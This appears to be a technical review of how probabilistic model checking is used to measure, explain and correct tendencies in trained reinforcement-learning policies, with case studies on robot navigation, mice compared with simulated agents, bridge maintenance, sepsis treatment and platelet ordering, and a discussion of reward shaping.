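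The Racetrack study included such a check. When the probability of a failed speed change rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the network reached the goal about as often as the best possible policy only when it started near the goal line. From other starting points it did clearly worse, so failed speed changes were not the only reason for its failures.

A model can use intervals when exact transition probabilities are unknown. If we know only that the "middle" robot drifts to the wall on 5% to 20% of its moves from the open, a checker returns a range of 0.056 to 0.222 for the probability that it ever reaches the wall. The intervals can be estimated from recordings of the real robot, and the range then has a stated confidence level. In a larger model the range may be wider than necessary, because the checker can assume the worst value in one state and the best in another even if both depend on the same floor.

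Neither reply covers what the model leaves out. A transition with probability 0 stays at 0 in an interval model, so if the model has no people in it, no choice of intervals will add a person who pushes the robot. The same goes for a camera that gives the network different input from the simulation, or wheels that wear down over months. Marzari and colleagues list such mismatches among the field's open problems, along with rare failures over long periods.

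The remaining option is to test the real robot. At two minutes per run, the 9,701 runs needed for a precise estimate would take almost two weeks of continuous driving, but confirming a strong tendency takes far fewer runs. If the model predicts that the robot will be beside the wall at some point in every run, and this happens in all 20 test runs, the true probability is at least 0.83 at 95% confidence. The same 20 runs would be almost useless for checking a crash probability of 0.01, since there is an 82% chance that none of them would include a crash.

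## Which tendencies have been found in policies that move among obstacles?

No published study appears to have built the exact Markov chain of a trained policy and computed how often the policy is near an obstacle. Earlier results on obstacles, such as Gross and Spieker's exact check of Avoidance and the sampled estimates in the Racetrack study, are about collisions rather than how close the policy comes to obstacles.

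*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) includes a label for keeping a minimum distance between the agents in a team, rather than between an agent and an obstacle. Its method checks decision trees that imitate the trained networks.

The evidence about closeness is therefore indirect. It comes from a chain estimated from recorded runs, a model of how people walk, searches for bad decisions in neural networks, and the recorded paths of mice and simulated agents.

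### A chain of distance bands

Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021), in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, came closest to a direct check. They used the algorithm DDPG to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner, to reach a goal without hitting anything. They had no exact model of its surroundings, so they recorded 300 runs of a policy and noted the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle at each step. These records give a Markov chain with five states: far away (3 metres or more, in their example), three progressively closer bands, and a crash. The transition probabilities are the observed frequencies.

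A second chain with two states represents the mission. At each step the mission ends with probability 1/L, where L is the average length of the recorded runs. Dong and colleagues combined the two chains in PRISM and defined five properties:

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Safety | Probability that the mission ends without a crash |
| Resilience | 1 minus the total deviation from a route that is always far away, as a share of the largest possible total |
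| Robustness | Probability that the mission ends without a crash, given that the robot enters the closest band |
| Detection | 1 minus the expected number of steps until the robot enters the closest band, as a share of the expected length of a mission without a crash |
| Recovery | Expected number of steps from entering the closest band until the robot is far away again |

Resilience is the best measure of a tendency to keep close to obstacles. Suppose the three bands around an obstacle have deviations of 1, 2 and 3, with 3 for the closest band, and the deviation is 0 outside them. A robot that spends half its steps outside the bands and half in the middle band has an average deviation of 1 per step. The largest possible average is 3, so its resilience is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A robot that is always in the closest band has a resilience of 0.

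The names "safety" and "detection" are misleading. The paper describes safety as the probability of completing the mission successfully, but the chain doesn't record whether the robot reached its goal. The safety score was high early in training, before the robot had ever reached the goal. A high detection score is a bad sign as a measure of closeness, because it means that the robot gets into the closest band early.

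The formulas for resilience and detection also count up to a state that some runs never reach, which should make their values infinite. The published curves are finite, so they must come from a different calculation, which probably leaves out the runs that crash.

Dong and colleagues did not compute recovery, because PRISM and Storm can't calculate an expected count up to a nested LTL formula. A simpler query would avoid the nesting. The chain has no memory, so the time it takes to get away doesn't depend on how the robot got close, and the count can start in the closest band:

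`filter(state, R{"step"}=? [ F ("far" | "end") ], "closest")`

Here "closest" means the robot is in the closest band and the mission is still running, and "end" means the mission is over or the robot has crashed.

### What training and noise changed

The results are presented as curves, without exact figures. Over the first 300 episodes of training, the scores fluctuated and then settled. Resilience and detection settled without improving, so by these measures the robot did not learn to keep further from obstacles. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which included neither property. The reward did depend on the distance to obstacles, but the paper does not explain how. The curves seem to come from a single training run, so another seed might give a different result.

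They then added noise to a well-trained policy's sensor readings, with a standard deviation parameter from 0.1 to 2.0. More noise lowered safety and robustness, as expected, and the robot got into the closest band sooner. But resilience went up, as if a robot with worse sensors kept further from obstacles.

A likely reason, mentioned in the paper, is that resilience excludes runs that crash. Suppose 70 of 100 runs stay far from obstacles and the other 30 spend half their steps in the closest band. If all runs are equally long, resilience is 0.85. If noise makes 20 of those 30 runs crash, resilience rises to 0.94 for the remaining 80, although no run has moved further from obstacles.

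The baseline is another weakness. A robot can stay 3 metres from every obstacle only if all the gaps on its route are at least 6 metres wide, which is unlikely in a maze. A low resilience score may therefore be partly due to the maze, like the score of the robot in the narrow corridor. The chain has no choices left, so the minimum over all policies can't be computed from it.

The bands also leave out the robot's direction. A robot 1.5 metres from a wall is in the same state whether it is driving toward the wall or away from it, so the chain may misestimate how soon it will get closer. Dong and colleagues found that the scores changed little when they used more than 300 runs. The estimates are therefore fairly stable, but the bands may still be poorly chosen.

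### A pedestrian who walks in wavy lines

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, checked a model of a pedestrian. Earlier researchers had used reinforcement learning to describe how people walk along a path in virtual reality. The pedestrian has three tasks: avoid obstacles, collect litter and follow a line of waypoints. For each task, a table gives the value of turning left, going straight or turning right, depending on the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle, piece of litter or waypoint. The pedestrian's overall preference is a weighted sum of the three values. One of the paper's examples works out like this:

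| Task | Weight | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the obstacle | 0.414 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.32 |
| Collect the litter | 0.215 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Follow the waypoints | 0.369 | 0 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

A formula called softmax turns the sums into probabilities. If qᵢ is the sum for movement i, then

P(i) = e^(qᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(qⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how randomly the pedestrian moves. In the example, the pedestrian goes straight with probability 0.92 when τ is 0.05 and 0.44 when τ is 0.5.

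The tables don't settle every case. In this example, a second obstacle is as far away as the first, and the model doesn't specify which one the pedestrian avoids. If the pedestrian avoids the second, the probability of going straight at a temperature of 0.5 is 0.55 instead of 0.44. Junges and colleagues treat each such case as a choice in an MDP. `Pmin` and `Pmax` then give the range of answers over all ways of completing the model, not over different policies.

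The analysed environment was a 20 by 20 grid with two obstacles, two pieces of litter and seven waypoints, which gives an MDP of about 3 million states. The pedestrian's only task was to follow the waypoints. The queries were for the probability of reaching the other side, either eventually or within a given number of steps. At a low temperature, most runs reached it within 60 steps, but most needed more than 30, whereas a straight walk across takes about 20.

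Junges and colleagues conclude that the modelled pedestrian most likely walks in wavy lines, and they attribute this to the reward. The pedestrian earns a reward for visiting a waypoint, but there is no penalty for walking in a circle on the way. In many cases the pedestrian also has a substantial probability of walking off the grid, because the tables contain no information about the grid's edge.

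These results cover every run of the model, but they may not describe real people. *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the study, warns that the model quite likely contradicts what researchers have observed about human walking. It also lists the probability of not bumping into obstacles as a possible query, but its results for the pedestrian are about reaching the other side.

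The evidence on how the weights affect collisions is a set of simulated paths that the 2018 paper reproduces from an earlier study by Rothkopf and Ballard. With weights of 0.5 for approaching targets, 0.3 for avoiding obstacles and 0.2 for staying on the walkway, the walker did all three. When rewarded only for approaching targets, it left the walkway and hit obstacles, and when rewarded only for avoiding obstacles, it wandered into the corners. A few paths can't show how likely each behaviour is, but building the MDP with each set of weights and running the same queries could.

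The 2018 paper also has a robot cross an 8 by 8 grid without bumping into the pedestrian. The robot's policies were computed, not trained. One policy crosses safely within 10 steps with probability 0.92 and within 30 steps with probability 0.93. Another has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99. A designer who rewarded only crossings within 10 steps would get the first policy, which fails to cross safely within 30 steps 7% of the time, compared with 1% for the second.

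### Robots that circle to the right

Step-wise verification, which checks a network's individual decisions, can also use a label for whether an obstacle is near. *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* (2021) counts an obstacle as near when the sensor value in its direction is below 0.25, and checks rules such as "if an obstacle is near on the left, go straight or turn right".

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) checked 780 networks for loops as well as collisions, and only two passed every check. The researchers trained the networks with three algorithms, using 52 random seeds for each, and saved networks from five stages of training for every seed. All 780 had a success rate of at least 96% during training.

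The robot turns 30 degrees at a time, so 12 turns in the same direction bring it back to where it started. Because its policy is deterministic, it then circles forever. It can also get stuck alternating left and right turns without moving forward. The table gives the number of networks with each kind of loop, out of those for which the search finished.

| Algorithm | Alternating loop | Left circle | Right circle |
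|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 of 260 | 56 of 133 | 56 of 117 |
| Reinforce | 145 of 260 | 5 of 190 | 120 of 217 |
| PPO | 214 of 259 | 26 of 224 | 30 of 228 |

For Reinforce, 120 of the 125 circles (96%) were to the right. Unfinished searches can't explain this. The search for left circles did not finish for 70 Reinforce networks, but even if all 70 could circle left, there would be only 75 left circles. The 120 networks come from at least 24 different seeds, so the bias seems to come from the training method rather than one odd network.

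The reward doesn't explain the bias toward right turns either. The robot received more reward for getting closer to the target, a small penalty for each step, and +1 for reaching the target or −1 for a collision. None of these terms favours right turns, and the other two algorithms showed no clear bias with the same reward.

The table counts networks, and its numbers are not probabilities of behaviour. The search shows only that a loop is possible, so these robots don't necessarily turn right 96% of the time. For example, every DDQN network can enter an alternating loop, yet all of them succeeded on at least 96% of their training runs.

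*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that five trained models had no collisions in 100 random trials, but that a verifier found inputs for which each of them would hit a wall. Both results can be right, because 100 trials without a collision still allow a collision probability of up to 3% at 95% confidence.

More training can also bring a loop back. In 21 cases, a DDQN network that could not circle in one direction had a later version, from the same seed, that could. This happened 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO.

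### How close a robot dares to go

The 2022 study includes a measure of excessive caution. The researchers had noticed that some policies took short paths very close to obstacles, while others took long detours, even when the reward was the same. For each network, they searched between 0.18 and 1 metre for the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which the robot would still move forward. The inverse of this distance is the network's "bravery" score.

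Of the two networks that passed all the other checks, one needed twice as much space as the other before it would move forward. The researchers preferred the one that needed less space because it tends to take shorter paths and use less energy. They consider driving close to obstacles desirable as long as the robot never hits one. A robot that keeps far from obstacles may also fail to reach a target next to one.

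Two robots with the same score might spend very different amounts of time near obstacles. Detecting this difference would require recorded runs or a model of the arena.

### Mice follow walls, but trained agents do not

In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) recorded runs from eight mice and from simulated agents in a copy of the same arena. The arena is a hexagon with 331 cells and some obstacles. A mouse has to cross it to reach water while a robot "predator" chases the mouse and, when close, blows air at it. The simulated agents, trained with the TDMPC-2 algorithm, received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal without capture and −1 for being caught.

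The success rates were similar, but the paths were not:

| Measure | Mice | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without capture | 86% | about 80% |
| Paths that followed the wall | about 70% | 0% |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Average steps per run | 14.04 | 7.09 |
| Runs with waiting near the start | 27.7% | 0% |

A path counts as following the wall if more than 70% of its positions are within a tenth of the arena's diameter of the wall. In an empty hexagon, roughly 40% of the area is that close to the wall, so a path spread evenly over the arena would not count. The agents' 0% means that no path passed the 70% threshold, though the agents may still have been near a wall some of the time.

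The danger in this task is the predator, not the wall. Han and colleagues found that the agents often chose slightly shorter routes that took them dangerously close to the predator, which can be treated as a moving obstacle.

These are shares of recorded paths. An exact check would be difficult even with only 331 cells, because the model would have to include the agent's position, the predator's position and the cell the predator is heading for, which gives up to 331³, or about 36 million, combinations.

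The reward explains part of the difference, because it has no term for walls and discounting favours a quick arrival. As a rough calculation, suppose the agent can choose between its own quick route and a slower one with the mice's success rate, and that the reward arrives at the end of the run. With a discount factor of γ, the quick route is worth γ^7.09 × (0.80 − 0.20) and the slow one γ^14.04 × (0.86 − 0.14), so the quick route is better when γ is below about 0.974.

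A larger penalty for capture should make the slow route more attractive. When Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties by 200 during training, the agents explored more of the arena and followed walls more often. But smaller factors had little effect, although in the rough calculation a factor of 2 is enough at a discount factor of 0.95. The size of the penalty is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

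Even Han and colleagues' most cautious agents, which waited near the start about as often as mice, used the middle of the arena more than mice did. The researchers suggest that these agents had learned when the middle was safe and took the shorter path at those times. Mice keep following the wall even after they have mastered the task, probably because the habit is innate.

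## How can the cause of a tendency be traced?

Han and colleagues tested one explanation of their agents' routes by changing the penalty and retraining them. With a model of the environment, we can also test explanations for a policy that is already trained. The usual way is to change the policy's inputs or actions, rebuild the Markov chain and repeat the query.

Queries on the original chain can't show why a network chooses its actions, because networks that respond to different inputs can induce the same chain, as with the 82 taxi policies in an earlier section. In the room from the first section, a robot that always takes "side" might have a network that responds to the wall, responds to the robot's position, or outputs "side" for every input.

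Model checking alone can still narrow the search for a cause. In the model from *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, for example, at least 44% of patients reach a state with an organ-failure score in the top quarter, whatever the treatment. If the rate under a policy is close to 44%, the policy is therefore not the cause.

A counterexample narrows the search to part of the chain. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) defines it as a minimal part of the model that contains the violating behaviour. The "side" robot violates `P<=0.5 [ F "wall" ]`. Its single step from the open to the wall has probability 0.8, which already exceeds the limit, so the counterexample has only two states. It identifies the choice made in the open, but not the input that led to it.

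### Removing an input

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, test one input at a time:

1. Build the policy's chain and compute the probability of interest.
2. Set all the weights that lead from the input into the network's first layer to zero.
3. Rebuild the chain with the changed network and the same MDP, and compute the probability again.

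Removing the agent's x coordinate in the Avoidance game lowered the probability of no collision within 100 steps from 0.68 to 0.25. Removing the passenger's x coordinate from a taxi policy left the probability of completing two jobs at 1.

The word "removing" is slightly misleading, because setting an input's weights to zero has the same effect as fixing the input at 0. If the column numbers start at 0, the network in Avoidance always acted as if the agent were in the first column. The drop to 0.25 shows the effect of this wrong information, and an agent trained without the coordinate might do much better.

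An input can therefore seem important even if it carries no information. Suppose a robot's input always includes the room number, 7. The number can't help the robot choose between actions, but a network that has only ever received 7 may behave strangely when it receives 0.

Duplicate inputs cause the opposite error. If a robot brakes whenever its laser or its camera detects an obstacle, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both makes it crash. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, address this by averaging an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs, so the laser and camera would share the credit. But the 47 inputs of the sepsis policy have about 140 trillion combinations. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Simsek, 2025) therefore proposes a method for approximating the values.

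### Shuffling an input

Another method leaves the network unchanged and shuffles the values of one input across the states of the chain. If the network often chooses a different action in a state after the shuffle, the input is important there. COOL-MC repeats this for every input and labels each state with its most important input.

The labels can then appear in queries, an approach that Gross and Spieker (2025), in *PCTL Model Checking for Temporal RL Policy Safety Explanations*, call temporal safety explanations. For the platelet policy from earlier sections, this query gives the probability that the day of the week is not the most important input on some Friday:

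`P=? [ F ("friday" & !"imp_d") ]`

Shuffling uses only values that occur somewhere in the chain, but it can combine them in impossible ways, such as full stock and empty shelves on the same day. It also counts every changed action, even if the change doesn't affect the outcome.

### Changing an action

One can test whether a decision causes a failure by replacing that decision. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, did this for a cleaning robot. They found the states in which the policy's action could lead directly to a failure, replaced the action there, and checked the new chain. The replacement was either the network's second choice or a suggestion from the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which was given the task either as a plain English description or as PRISM code.

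| Probability of… | Original | Second choice | Suggestion from description | Suggestion from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.660 | 0.406 | 0.422 |
| charging at the wrong time | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| changing rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| idling wrongly | 0.023 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |

The wrong room changes disappear with any of the replacements, so their cause is the last decision before the failure. A much earlier decision may cause the agent to run out of energy, since the battery is almost empty by the last step. The table is not enough to confirm this, because better suggestions might have helped more. With a more specific task description, the probability of running out of energy fell to 0.265.

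A stricter test would leave the choice open in those states, keep the policy's actions everywhere else, and compute `Pmin`, the lowest probability that changing the last decisions could achieve. Any remaining probability must come from earlier decisions or from chance.

The language model also explained each failure, and Gross and Spieker judged about three quarters of the first 44 explanations for the energy query to be sensible. But the model had no access to the network, so it could explain why an action was bad but not why the network chose it.

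These checks compare averages over all runs. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* extends the logic behind PCTL with operators for what-if questions about a single observed path, such as whether a run that ended in a crash would have ended differently after another action.

### Comparing neuron activity

In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) collect the states relevant to a PCTL property, run the policy's neural network on each, and record the activity of every neuron. Neurons whose activity rises and falls together get a strong link. One algorithm then ranks the neurons by their links, and another sorts them into clusters.

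For a taxi policy, they compared the 12 states relevant to finishing one job with the 206 relevant to finishing two. The highest-ranked neuron was in the first hidden layer for one job and in the third for two. The clusters overlapped by about 97%, so largely the same parts of the network handle both. For two jobs, the highest-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs done. Removing them lowered the success probability from 1 to 0.25, as if the taxi picked one of the four destinations at random.

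Twelve states are very few for this method. With 12 data points, two unrelated neurons have a correlation beyond ±0.58 about 5% of the time. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 pairs, so about 25,000 of them could look linked by chance.

Removing inputs is a useful cross-check, but the single-job test is weak. When Gross and Spieker removed the fuel level, the destination's x coordinate and the number of jobs done, the success probability fell to 0. The number of jobs done is already 0 until the first job is finished, so setting it to 0 can't have contributed to the fall. The first destination is also the same in every run, so its coordinate is like the room number above.

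### Bridges: a bias that may not cause the failures

Gross applied several of these methods to the bridge policy from earlier sections. Under this policy, a bridge fails within 20 years with probability 0.0355, although the lowest possible probability is 0. The policy is a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons. Its inputs include the year, the remaining budget and the condition of each bridge on a scale from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent).

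Gross measured how strongly the network's output reacts to a small change in each input, averaged over the states of the chain. The average was 2.09 for bridge 1's condition, 1.28 for bridge 2's and 0.88 for bridge 3's. One would expect the network to react most to whichever bridge is in the worst condition, but it didn't:

| Bridge in poor condition | Reaction to bridge 1's condition | Reaction to the poor bridge's own condition |
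|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 1.23 |

Gross concludes from the feature analysis that the policy is biased toward bridge 1. The chain only supplied the list of states. This bias doesn't mean that bridge 1 gets the most repairs, since the policy's most common action gives a major repair only to bridge 3. A network that repairs bridge 3 on a fixed schedule would react little to that bridge's condition and might still keep it safe.

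To see whether the bias matters, we could compute each bridge's probability of failure separately. If bridges 2 and 3 rarely fail, the bias is harmless. It would also help to feed the network the three conditions in a different order, as with the robot that preferred the second target on its list.

Three other checks combined a changed policy with model checking:

- Gross reduced bridge 1's condition to three levels. The failure probability barely moved, from 0.03547 to 0.03542, so the policy doesn't need the exact rating. It may still need the rough one.
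- Replacing every "rebuild the bridge" action with a major repair left the probability at 0.0355.
- When the network always received a year from the last budget cycle (years 16 to 19), the probability rose to 0.0754. Gross reports that the other cycles gave the same value as the original policy.

The last check shows that the policy takes less care of the bridges near the end of the 20 years. Gross calls this a form of reward hacking, because the agent saves on repairs when later failures no longer reduce its reward. But this neglect doesn't seem to explain the 0.0355, since a network that never receives the final years fails just as often. This fits the model, where an unrepaired bridge loses at most one point a year and a bridge in fair condition can't fail within four years. The damage would come after year 20 if the bridges were still in use.

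The cause of the failures is therefore still unknown. Gross also warns that the transition probabilities and deterioration rates are artificial, so the absolute figures should be treated with caution. Only the probabilities for conditions 4 to 7 come from an earlier study, which modelled the cables of a bridge. Gross argues that findings such as the bias are properties of the policy and may carry over to similar environments. The finding most likely to carry over is the lack of care near the end, because it follows from the time limit in the reward. The averages for the three bridges depend on which states the chain contains, and therefore on the artificial rates.

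### Sepsis: reliance on the previous dose

The sepsis policy chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Its survival probability of 0.8751 is the highest that any policy achieves in the model, where the lowest is 0.633, so there are no avoidable deaths to explain. Removing the fluid dose of the previous four hours from the policy's inputs lowered survival more than removing any other input, and shuffling ranked this dose first in 93.4% of the states.

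The study suggests that the policy may continue or adjust the last dose without responding to the patient's condition. If so, it might fail for patients whose earlier doses don't match their condition in the usual way.

The way the policy was trained suggests another explanation. It first learned to copy an optimal policy that Storm had computed, and during further training a filter replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The network therefore only had to tell 716 patient conditions apart, and the previous dose may be a convenient way to do so. A query could test the first explanation directly. If "high_dose" labels states with a large previous dose and "no_fluids" those in which the policy gives none, a policy that mostly repeats doses should have a low value for this:

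`P=? [ F ("high_dose" & "no_fluids") ]`

Relying on the previous dose may also be correct. Doctors tend to give more fluid to sicker patients, so the dose contains information about the patient's condition, and too much fluid can do harm. The study notes that dosing history and condition are correlated by construction in this model. A high rank for one correlated input doesn't mean the network ignores the others.

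The study also reports a probability of 1 that a patient reaches a state in which the previous dose is the most important input. This adds little, because almost every state has that label. As with actions, the share of steps with that label would be more informative than the share of states.

The model comes from about 17,000 patient records from 2001 to 2012, and the study warns against using it to guide treatment.

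### Platelets: the order that never matters

In Gross's platelet study, the policy fills the store completely within 200 steps with probability 0.0105, compared with 0.029 for running out of stock. The minimum probabilities are 0 for a full store and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for running out. These minimums may come from different policies, since a blood bank that orders as much as possible rarely runs out and one that orders nothing never fills its store. A multi-objective query could show how low both probabilities can be at once.

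Removing single inputs had very uneven effects on the probability of running out:

| Removed input | Probability of running out |
|---|---|
| none | 0.029 |
| units with 5 days left | about 0.33 |
| units with 4 days left | about 0.29 |
| day of the week | slightly lower |
| pending order | unchanged |

Gross concludes that the policy relies heavily on the count of fresh stock to prevent shortages. But a sensible policy that receives a count of 0 should order more and run out less often. The sharp rise in shortages suggests that the network uses the count in some other way.

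This input may indicate the day of the week. The blood bank can't order at weekends, so no fresh units arrive on Sunday or Monday morning. A network that always receives 0 may therefore act as if every day were Monday. This would also explain why removing the day input does no harm, although average demand ranges from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays. A first test would be to remove both inputs together.

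The pending order has no effect on either probability, which Gross attributes to the policy having learned to manage without it. A simpler explanation is that, in the model, each order arrives before the policy places the next one, so nothing is pending when it decides. Yet the pending order ranks as the most important input in some states when importance is measured by shuffling. The blood bank first reaches these states after about 9.5 steps on average. The shuffling probably gave the network pending orders at times when there can't be any, or changed its output in states where it has no decision to make.

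Gross also replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. The policy orders 14 units in 11.8% of the states, but the probability of running out changed only from 0.029 to 0.0287. Gross infers that the policy places these orders when stock is ample. It could also be that the blood bank is rarely in those states, or that the policy makes up the difference the next day. Counting how often the policy orders 14 units as it runs would test whether those states are rare.

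The demand figures are based on a single regional blood bank in the Netherlands, so Gross cautions that the results may not apply elsewhere.

### Would simulation have been enough?

For many of these findings, simulated runs or a list of states would have done nearly as well as a model checker.

| Finding | Where it came from | Would simpler statistics show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges fail with probability 0.0355, minimum 0 | model checking | the 0.0355 to within about 0.01, from 1,000 runs, but not the minimum |
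| The policy reacts most to bridge 1 | feature analysis | yes, from recorded states |
| Failures double with late years as input | both | yes, from about 1,000 runs of each version |
| The previous dose ranks first in sepsis | feature analysis | yes, from a list of states |
| Removing that dose costs the most survival | both | yes, if it leads the next input clearly |
| Platelets run out with probability 0.029, minimum 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | model checking | the 0.029, but not the minimum |
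| Removing fresh stock makes shortages 11 times as likely | both | yes, from a few hundred runs |

The model checker was essential for the minimums, because they cover all policies. Even for the best platelet policy, one would have to simulate about 3 billion runs to expect a single shortage. The model checker also measures very small effects. Detecting the change from 0.03547 to 0.03542 in the bridge study by simulation would take about 100 million independent runs of each version, although a difference that small hardly matters for bridge maintenance.

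## How are findings used to revise the reward or the training?

A designer who has measured a tendency and traced its cause can try to remove it by changing the reward or the training procedure. One round of revision has five steps:

1. Measure the tendency and compare it with a baseline.
2. Find the cause.
3. Change one thing, such as one term of the reward.
4. Retrain with several random seeds. For comparison, train as many policies for equally long without the change.
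5. Check every specification on every new policy, including the specifications that the old policy met.

If a check fails, the designer returns to step 2. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a similar loop in its process for building safety arguments. Verification covers more than the reward, and developers can use the results to go back and revise the training and the test plans.

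What to change depends on the cause of the tendency. The robot that favoured the second target on its list had a suitable reward, and shuffling the list helped. But if the optimal policy for a reward has the tendency, more training with that reward can't remove it. Standard training also may not improve a behaviour that its objective leaves out. The TurtleBot, for example, did not learn to keep further from obstacles.

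A change may work for one seed by luck. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that training settings tuned on very few seeds often do poorly on new ones. Tuning the size of a penalty carries the same risk, so it is safer to choose the size with one group of seeds and test it with another.

### How large should a penalty be?

The robot that chooses between a short route beside an obstacle and a longer clear route has a tendency that comes from its reward. Its return is 4.877 on the short route and 4 on the clear one. Suppose we add a penalty c for each move beside the obstacle. The short route has 3.940 such moves on average, so the clear route becomes the better choice when

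4.877 − 3.940c < 4

which means that c must be above about 0.223.

| Penalty per move beside the obstacle | Return, short route | Return, clear route | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.88 | 4 | short route |
| 0.2 | 4.09 | 4 | short route |
| 0.25 | 3.89 | 4 | clear route |
| 0.5 | 2.91 | 4 | clear route |
| 1.3 | −0.25 | 4 | clear route |

The best policy changes all at once when the penalty crosses a threshold, so a designer who tried penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the reward was not the cause. A penalty just above the threshold, such as 0.25, is also a poor choice because the two returns differ by only 0.11, and an imperfectly trained policy may still take the short route.

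Raising the crash penalty can also make the clear route best, but it takes a much larger change. With a crash penalty of K, the return on the short route is 9.606 − 3.940 − 0.0394K, which falls below 4 when K is above about 42.3, more than twice the original 20. The threshold depends heavily on the crash probability in the model. If each move had a 0.005 chance of a crash instead of 0.01, the crash penalty would have to exceed 92.3, while the penalty for closeness would have to exceed 0.361. If the robot never crashed beside the obstacle, no crash penalty would have any effect.

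A penalty that is too large creates a new tendency. Suppose a second building has only the short route, and the robot may also stop at the start for a return of 0. Stopping is better when 4.877 − 3.940c is negative, so the robot gives up if the penalty c is above about 1.24. A penalty of 0.5 works in both buildings. With a penalty of 2, the robot never goes near an obstacle, but it also never delivers anything in the second building. The query `P=? [ F "goal" ]` would reveal this if someone runs it on a model of the second building.

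The right penalty also depends on how the designer defines "near". If "near" means within 1 metre, two of the moves on the clear route also count as near, and c has to exceed 0.452. If it means within 2 metres, all six count, and any penalty makes the clear route even less attractive.

A change that removes the tendency may break another specification. For example, the old policy met `R{"moves"}<=5 [ F "end" ]`, but the new one violates it because it always takes 6 moves.

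### Why potential-based shaping can't remove the tendency

The designer could instead reward the robot for each move that is clear of the obstacle. Any bonus above about 0.146 makes the clear route best. But a bonus above 1 exceeds the penalty for a move, so a robot that can turn round would earn the most reward by driving up and down the clear route forever.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal without penalising it for driving away. The bicycle went round the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their description, quoted in Klassen's 2016 slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

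The slides explain a paper of the same name, in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave a form of extra reward that avoids such loops. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state. Each transition from a state s to a state s′ then earns an additional

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the additions along a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ are

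(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials in between cancel out. If every final state has a potential of 0, each run gains −Φ(s₀), whichever route it takes.

For example, a designer might give the four squares beside the obstacle a potential of −2 and every other state a potential of 0. On the short route, the robot loses 2 when it enters the first square, gains nothing on the moves between squares, and gains 2 when it leaves the last square for the goal. If it crashes on the way, it gains the 2 when it crashes. These changes sum to 0 in both cases, as they do on the clear route, so the short route still has the higher return, 4.877 compared with 4.

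The terms also cancel when rewards are discounted. Klassen notes that this shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The order of all policies by return therefore stays the same, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. So if the optimal policy keeps close to obstacles, it will still be optimal after any amount of this shaping.

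The potential must be 0 in every final state. This is easy to get wrong for the crash state because it also counts as near. Giving it a potential of −2 would lower the return of every run that crashes by 2, the same as raising the crash penalty from 20 to 22. Müller and Kudenko add that the potential must also be 0 in the last state before a time limit cuts off a training run.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that adding any reward that is not potential-based can change the optimal policy in some environments. A penalty for closeness is not potential-based, so it can remove the tendency but can also create new ones.

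Potential-based shaping may still help if the tendency comes from incomplete training, because it affects what the agent tries first. How much it helps depends on details such as the agent's initial estimates of each action's value. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25 × 25 grid with an ideal potential. The agent learned the route quickly with initial estimates of 0.01, but had not settled after 100,000 steps with estimates of −1 or 1.

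### Shaping against a moving opponent

*On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) combined shaping with model checking. The agent crosses a 6 × 6 grid while an opponent that is also learning tries to collide with it. The agent receives +100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other move.

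They tried two potentials, one based on the distance to the goal and the other on how often the agent has avoided a collision in each cell. They also tried leaving the reward unchanged and having the agent take its second choice when its preferred action would lead to a collision. After training, they extracted a Markov chain from each version and used PRISM to compute the probability of reaching the goal.

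| Defence | Collision rate at the end of training | Reaches the goal within 100 steps | Ever reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
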